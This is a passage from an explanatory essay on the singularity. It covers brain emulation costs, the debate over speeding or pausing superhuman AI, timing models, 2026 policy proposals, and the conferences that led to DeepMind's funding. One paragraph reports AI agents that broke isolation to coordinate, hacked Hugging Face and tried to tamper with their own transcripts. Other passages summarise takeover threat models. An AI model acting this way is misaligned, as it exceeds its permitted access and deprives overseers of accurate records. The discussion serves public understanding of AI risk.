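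The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, or around $86 billion for a human brain. Most of the cost comes from paying people to check the computer's tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, of $200–300 million to photograph a mouse brain and $7–21 billion to check the result.

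Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human emulation would take about 10^19 operations per second, which is also Kurzweil's upper estimate for copying a particular person's mind. Enough RTX 5090 graphics cards to reach that rate at peak speed would cost about $100 million, though memory and the links between chips are a tighter limit.

Brain emulation most lacks data on how a living brain behaves. A wiring map comes from a dead brain and mostly doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. Researchers have not yet recorded every neuron at once in any animal. They can record about half of the neurons in the worm and around a million of the 70 million in mice. They also don't know which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues mention hormones, support cells and individual proteins as candidates. The University of Warwick says a complete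 map of the connections in a human brain is far beyond what is technically and economically feasible at present. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, expects human emulation to take a few decades.

A widely shared video from March 2026 made the field look more advanced than it is. The San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a digital fly walking around a virtual world. Eon Systems (2026) said that a successful human upload "should feel like you". The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the response from Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington, which connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a digital fly's body and trained the combination to walk. Since training can make up for the wrong brain, a digital fly's ability to walk doesn't prove that its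 brain works like a fly's.

Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, conceded that the model was not a full copy of a fly. Supporters of brain emulation also complained, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Such tests matter even more for people, because an upload that merely behaved like Dave would satisfy his friends, but Chalmers's argument requires every part to do what the original part did.

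### Which predictions need conscious machines

If Searle, Seth, or Koch and Tononi are right and no digital computer is ever conscious, the forecasts of computing prices, time horizons and economic growth would be unaffected, because they don't involve conscious experience. An intelligence explosion would still be possible and could still be dangerous, since an unconscious system can carry out a harmful plan as effectively as a conscious one. Only an argument like Penrose's, that computers can't match what people do, would count against these predictions.

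Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that by 2029 machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them. This prediction could come true even if the machines were not conscious.

Uploading would fail as a way to survive death, however good the copy. The later stages of Kurzweil's merger, in which the biological brain becomes dispensable, would fail too, although people could still use brain implants to connect to powerful machines for as long as their brains lasted. Kurzweil could still be right that intelligence will spread from Earth through the universe, but if it spread in digital computers, those computers would have no conscious experience.

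## Whether to hasten or slow superhuman AI

Many people who take forecasts of superhuman AI seriously want it as soon as possible, because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, the year he forecasts for the singularity, so he has a personal reason to hope it isn't delayed. Others who accept the same forecasts want to delay superhuman AI or never build it, because they expect people to lose control of it. The two groups disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether waiting would make it less likely, and whether people who don't exist yet should count.

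### The case for speed

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could treat. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". He wants people to deliberately speed up technology so that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true.

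Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an expected 820 million deaths, or nearly 14 years' worth at the present rate, so one could use the same reasoning to argue against haste. He leaves this out because he sees no such risk, having argued in an essay four months earlier that AI is only mathematics and code and has no goals of its own.

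In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He thought lifespans might double to about 150 years and poor countries' economies might, at best, grow by 20% a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Faster discovery would not save everyone, though. Tuberculosis is curable but still kills more than a million people a year, largely because patients don't get a diagnosis or treatment in time. Weaker AI may provide much of the medical benefit. The medical case for superhuman AI is strongest for ageing and the hardest diseases, where other approaches may not work soon.

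Supporters of speed also argue that anyone who slows down lets a rival take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarises Amodei's view that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. The dilemma is a good argument against one company stopping alone, but it also favours an agreement that binds everyone. The argument for speed also assumes that the winner will control what it builds, since winning the race is worth nothing if nobody can control superhuman AI.

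### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became worried after meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, he warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a tiny robot could copy itself. Joy also expected small groups to be able to misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to give up some of the research behind them.

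Kurzweil replied that this would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and other diseases. He also argued that dangerous technologies emerge from thousands of small, useful advances, so only a totalitarian government could stop them, and that a ban would drive the work underground to the least responsible people. He accepted narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the wild, and expected defences to keep up with threats much as antivirus software keeps up with computer viruses. But in his 2005 book, he conceded that no purely technical defence would be reliable against superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence could find a way around whatever a lesser one designed.

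The history of biological weapons provides some evidence for both men's views. The United States gave them up in 1969, which Joy cited as a model. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

AI currently looks easier to police than Joy feared. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of chips from a handful of suppliers, and inspectors could find these data centres without watching every citizen. But if computing costs fall as fast as in the calculation by Genewein and colleagues, work that now needs a huge data centre will be cheap within ten years. A limit on large data centres would therefore become easier to evade unless it also restricted research into more efficient methods. Policing research is much closer to what Kurzweil feared.

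### A failure nobody can learn from

Good had no method for making his ultraintelligent machine docile, and he later changed his mind about wanting one early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that building the machine would lead to humanity's "extinction" rather than its survival. He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping it.

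Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals down, and it may acquire goals that only resemble the intended ones. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and a superhuman system could take those from people. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to take over. If the methods then fail on a system strong enough to do so, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

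In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarises their proposal as a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superhuman AI eventually, with help from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence.

The dispute depends largely on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If abilities grow gradually, people should see serious failures that they can survive and study. One happened in July 2026, when OpenAI gave cybersecurity tasks to about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with their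 own transcripts.

Investigators reconstructed the attack, which supports the hope that people can learn from early failures. But a more capable system might have succeeded in hiding the evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Their near-certainty of extinction requires the stronger claim that nothing people learn from weaker systems will work well enough on stronger ones, which nobody has shown.

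Rapid progress could also cause great harm while people still control AI. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, which could tempt its rivals to attack first.

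Legislatures would struggle to respond. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's AI Act, for example, took more than three years to go from proposal to law in force. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, those three years would bring more than thirty years of progress at today's pace.

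### Speeding up protection first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle course in "My techno-optimism" (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filters that stop the spread of disease, vaccines, and software that is harder to break into. These technologies would be useful whether superhuman AI arrives soon or late, and work on them can start without a worldwide agreement.

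However, some tools help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. It is also unclear what would protect people from a superhuman AI with harmful goals. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin therefore considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. That would require much the same international control over chips as a pause would.

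### How much risk is a year worth?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates what humanity loses by developing advanced technology later. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them.

Bostrom concludes that this favors safety over speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

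The answer is very different if only people now alive count. If superhuman AI would end death, about 0.7% of them, or 60 million out of 8.2 billion, would die during each year of delay. At low levels of risk, a year's delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. On the 2003 view, a reduction of one ten-millionth of a point is enough, about seven million times less.

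Both views fit into a simple model. Let x be the risk that launching superhuman AI kills everyone, s the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m the share of the potential benefit lost with each year of waiting. It is best to wait until

x = m/(m + s)

The table is based on an assumed risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, so s is about 0.105.

| What a year of waiting loses | m | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
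|---|---|---|---|
| One year of a billion-year future | 0.0000001% | 0.000001% | 160 years |
| Humanity's future, with a 0.1% chance, to some other disaster | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| The people who die that year | 0.73% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| The people who die, at the rate in Bostrom's 2026 model | 2.5% | 19% | 5 months |

The 29-year row still includes all future generations, but adds dangers such as nuclear war that superhuman AI might prevent. These dangers make some AI risk acceptable even to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

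The best length of wait also depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk. With m at 0.73%, the wait falls from 11 years to about four if the risk halves every year. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best in the model, because people would die faster than the risk declined. The case for haste also weakens if superhuman AI wouldn't end death. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.07 percentage points.

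### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom's 2026 paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superhuman AI would give them about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, AI raises life expectancy as long as

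(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Adding a discount of 3% a year to the same model lowers it to about 44%. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die immediately.

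When the launch date can vary, the best wait in his models is usually months or a few years, and much longer if the risk starts very high. These waits are probably too short because he gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. For people with 40 years left on average, that chance has to be 2.5%, more than three times the actual yearly death rate. Most deaths occur in old age, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his models imply. In the table above, this difference alone lengthens the wait from five months to 11 years. The true figure is somewhat below 11 years because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

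Bostrom often favours moving quickly until superhuman AI is available and then pausing briefly before using it widely, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the actual system, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. This approach only works if the developers can keep the finished system contained, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

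The best launch date also differs between people. Someone who is 85 and ill has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy child. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without superhuman AI.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy, but he lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by driving work into secret military programmes, or by letting chips and algorithms improve until a sudden and more dangerous jump follows. According to a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he set aside the interests of future generations, and other important factors would also affect the best date. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still calls such accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances.

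### From open letters to a refusal

In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

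The Hugging Face attack led people inside the AI companies to take up the dispute. Altman said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models, according to Axios. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at its launch, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

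In an open letter, employees at the world's biggest AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that these tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) makes the letter sound stronger than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that governments and companies have to prepare such tools in advance, because it will be too late to start when they need them.

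Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's argument for pausing late, though Amodei wants to slow down before superhuman AI exists.

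He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

Altman agreed and promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't stop a loop of self-improvement inside a laboratory.

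Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days. He believes that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He sees AI as a contest with China, and he and his allies consider the safety concerns overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). However, the White House itself pushed for limits on the latest models in June (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*).

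Amodei's plan also met criticism in China. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports chip restrictions, and it shows how hard it is to ask a rival to slow down while trying to stay ahead of it.

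### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks and have their models independently tested. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the assessments would also cover training and internal use, and that regulators could block models they considered too dangerous. The law would also require evaluators inside the companies, set safety thresholds for companies to meet before making their models more capable, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

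The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a powerful new model to develop more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its first sale of shares to the public. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research projects continue. It says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems.

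A waiting period lengthens the time between generations, so it slows the acceleration without stopping it. With the three-month delay that Li and colleagues modelled, the number of software doublings itself doubled about every 6.4 months, and this interval grows in proportion to the delay. If training and testing already take three months, Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period would make little difference, raising the interval to about 7.4 months. The 90-day legal version would nearly double it, to almost 13 months.

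Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collects criticism from people who want stronger measures. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, which fits this calculation. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that regulators can't reliably tell which models are dangerous, so their approval might give false reassurance. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes the essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have done none of this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

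In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If so, Mowshowitz argues, Amodei's objection is about China and other rivals; otherwise, he needs a much better argument that companies can build superhuman AI safely. Mowshowitz also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

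Others think the plan goes too far. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, as saying that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check and that the rules would protect established companies. The article also reports that Google has released four new Gemini models since mid-October, so not every company has slowed down.

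OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Such limits would require an agreed measure of intelligence above the human level, which does not exist.

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their software is improving, how they supervise AI systems that influence important research decisions, and any incidents involving internal models. Current rules mostly miss this information because they focus on products, while a company would use its best research systems internally first. Reporting would help both sides of the dispute, since the figures could show whether an intelligence explosion is starting.

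For now, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a law may have a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could still veto it.

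## What conferences did for the idea

Before AI companies and governments argued about slowing superhuman AI, many of the people who took it seriously knew one another through small meetings. The meetings gave a speculative idea an audience and, in at least one case, led to funding for people trying to build such AI. Any further effect is usually hard to show, because people who go to a conference about the singularity tend to be interested in it already.

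### From a NASA symposium to Stanford

Vinge wrote his 1993 essay on the singularity for Vision-21, a symposium in Ohio sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Moravec also contributed a paper. The invitation gave Vinge a reason to develop at length what he had only sketched in *Omni*. NASA printed the essay in the proceedings, so later writers could cite a NASA publication, although the agency had not endorsed the argument. The essay probably reached far more people online and through the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, which reprinted it that winter, than at the symposium.

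The Extropians, a mostly Californian group who wanted technology to extend human life and intelligence without limit, held their first conference in 1994, with Moravec as the main speaker. Their email list probably mattered more than their conferences, because it ran all year and reached people who never attended. Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and the young Yudkowsky all posted to it. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins.

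On 1 April of the same year, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a free public symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panel also included the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, the computer scientist John Koza and Kevin Kelly. Stanford's computer science and philosophy departments were among the sponsors. The announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), says the recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec were "not the works of crackpots" but described shocking scenarios that deserved serious treatment.

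Joy's essay had just appeared in *Wired* when Moravec answered it in a talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* He saw essentially no chance of stopping the technologies that worried Joy and, like Kurzweil, expected defences to keep up with misuse. He also predicted that a robot vacuum cleaner able to map a house would be on sale before 2010, and that household robots with arms would follow, perhaps as early as 2010. Mapping vacuum cleaners appeared at about that time, but the general household robots did not.

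Most of the surviving praise for the symposium comes from people who were already sympathetic. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* calls it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years, but the institute promotes nanotechnology, and Merkle was affiliated with it. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* is by an attendee who drove 250 miles to be there. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Kelly recalled, "The question was serious."

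Some specialists on the programme disagreed with Kurzweil. Holland was sceptical because software had improved much more slowly than hardware. Hofstadter remained torn. In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, he compared books like Kurzweil's to good food blended with dog excrement so that nobody could separate the two. The symposium shows that respected scientists would discuss the idea in public, but not that it persuaded them.

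### The Singularity Summits and Singularity University

The Singularity Institute turned such discussions into an annual event. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which had sponsored Hofstadter's symposium, supported the summit, and Hofstadter was one of the speakers. Later summits alternated between the San Francisco area and New York until 2012, and typically drew several hundred people.

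The organisers also invited outsiders and critics. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, all spoke. Chalmers spoke in 2009, the year before he published his paper on the intelligence explosion. He might have written the paper anyway, but the summit gave him an early audience for his ideas.

Some sessions resembled activist gatherings more than academic conferences. The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of such hopes for technology, reported on a 2009 panel with no particular topic. Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute asked the panellists when each had realised he wanted to change the world. Thiel said he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he learned about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said that once he had realised there was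 a problem, it never occurred to him not to.

In 2008, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, a more commercial venture based at a NASA research centre in California. It is not an accredited university. In its early years, a ten-week summer course cost about $25,000, and executives could pay about $15,000 for nine days, more than four times as much per day. The fees show that companies and wealthy individuals would pay to hear about fast-changing technology, but a manager might attend to make contacts or learn about robotics without believing in a singularity.

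According to *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, Singularity University bought the "Singularity Summit" brand from Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The following year, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and focused on researching the dangers of superhuman AI. So the people most worried about an intelligence explosion gave up the word "singularity" to people who mostly promoted optimism about technology.

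### How DeepMind found its first investor

The 2010 summit had the best-documented consequence of any of these meetings. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to start DeepMind, a London company that would try to build artificial general intelligence. In a June 2026 conversation published by McDowell (2026) for Stanford's business school, Hassabis recalled that their business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The few British venture capitalists they approached were "quite confused".

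On Halloween 2009, Shane Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at a London meeting of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the talk's last slide, which set out a scenario for the early 2020s. In a blog post that year, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg criticised the Singularity Institute for betting everything on one carefully controlled project. He thought it should act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping any that failed to make progress.

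The institute didn't adopt Legg's plan, but its summit led him and Hassabis to Thiel, a venture capitalist. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists a talk that Hassabis gave at the summit in 2010, "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel at a party at Thiel's San Francisco house. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hassabis as saying, "I was preparing for that meeting for a year". Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and he had once been the world's second-best player under 14.

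Hassabis told Thiel that strong players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. The remark got him a meeting the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest at the first pitch, even though he had never invested outside the United States and needed some convincing that the company should stay in London. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

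Accounts differ slightly on where Hassabis and Thiel met. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, places the meeting at Yudkowsky's conference, whereas Metz and colleagues describe the party and don't mention the summit. In his 2021 book *Genius Makers*, Metz writes that Thiel gave the party for the summit's speakers. It therefore seems that the summit brought Hassabis to Thiel's house, and that the personal introduction and the chess then won Thiel's interest.

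Hassabis told his Stanford audience that the money, a couple of million dollars, was all of the company's early funding and that the founders took no salary. They were trying to train a program to play the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen, and for months it couldn't win a single point. As the money ran out, Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early, but then the program started winning.

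About two years after the party, Hassabis met DeepMind's next important backer, Elon Musk, at another conference, held by Thiel's investment fund. Musk told him he planned to colonise Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that superhuman machines could follow people there, a danger Musk had not considered, and Musk soon invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Metz and colleagues trace Musk's decision to help found OpenAI partly to his anger at losing influence over DeepMind.

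This is much stronger evidence than a list of speakers, because the people involved have described who introduced whom and how much money was involved. Legg also names Thiel and Musk as early investors in the abstract of a talk, *From academia to industry*. But most of the details come from accounts Hassabis gave many years later, and successful founders tend to tell neat stories about how they began.

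Later retellings can also give the singularity community too much credit. One writer named the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as an early funder of DeepMind alongside Thiel. Tallinn replied in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that this was "moderately misleading". His fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Nobody can know whether DeepMind would have existed without the summit. Legg knew the institute's work before 2010, so Yudkowsky might have introduced the founders to Thiel anyway, and they could have found another rich backer. Thiel also had investment reasons. According to a *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few other people believed in the idea, and he had stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and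 too mainstream. The summit most likely saved the founders time when they had few other options. In doing so, the institute, which feared uncontrolled superhuman AI, helped start one of the leading companies trying to build superhuman AI.

### Researchers respond

Established AI researchers mostly stayed away from the summits, but they could not easily ignore the public interest in them. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members included Margaret Boden, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first summit. AAAI asked them to respond to concerns about losing control of AI, and named both Good and Vinge in describing the task.

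Nineteen members of an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group working on these subjects recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and focusing on nearer-term problems, such as criminals using AI to write better computer viruses.

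The report gives no probabilities and hardly any of the panel's reasons for doubt, so it is evidence of what leading researchers believed but not a strong argument against the idea. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds. The panel agreed that more work on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

The singularity's promoters had clearly influenced what the panel discussed. Horvitz and Selman say some members felt that outsiders saw the subject as urgent, and give Kurzweil's book and the forthcoming film *The Singularity Is Near* as an example. Even a sceptical answer from a professional society gave the idea some standing. In 2012 Springer reprinted the report, under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a collection of scholarly essays on the singularity.

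The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought the two communities together more deliberately. In January 2015 it invited about 80 people to a private meeting in Puerto Rico, including Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and prominent academics. Thousands of people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Within two weeks Musk pledged $10 million for such research. The meeting gave him a specific project to fund and researchers ready to do the work, though it probably didn't create his concern, because he had been warning about AI in public since 2014.

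Two years later, the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar. Selman, who had helped lead the sceptical panel there eight years earlier, discussed superintelligence on stage with Kurzweil, Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and Chalmers. The participants adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90% of those who responded. One is that AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Another is that people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, since researchers have no consensus. A person could support both and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely. The institute also chose whom to invite, so the 90% figure does not measure agreement across the field.

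Horvitz is reportedly a co-author of the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility. Even if he is, a conference may not have changed his mind. AI had improved enormously since 2009, and the paper examines the kind of measurements and models that some members of his panel had wanted.

By 2026 the subject had also reached ordinary technical conferences. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report that ICML 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was hosting a workshop called "AI with Recursive Self Improvement". A workshop shows that enough researchers want to work on a problem, but not that they expect a singularity, since some may only want a program that can improve its own code.

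Field and colleagues recruited eight of their 25 interviewees through earlier workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One scientist at a leading company said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". These answers seem very different from the 2009 panel's, but Field and colleagues looked for people who already worked on or thought about the subject, and only 25 of the 182 they invited took part.

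A broader survey found more doubt about current methods. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question covered only that route, so a researcher could agree with the majority and still expect an intelligence explosion by another.

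## Popular writing and public expectations

Most people who have heard of the singularity read about it in a newspaper, a blog or a popular book, often several steps removed from the person who made the forecast. Kurzweil's date of 2045 shows how a forecast can change as it is repeated. In 2026, news outlets in at least five countries reported it, some as though he had only just announced it.

### How a 2005 forecast became news in 2026

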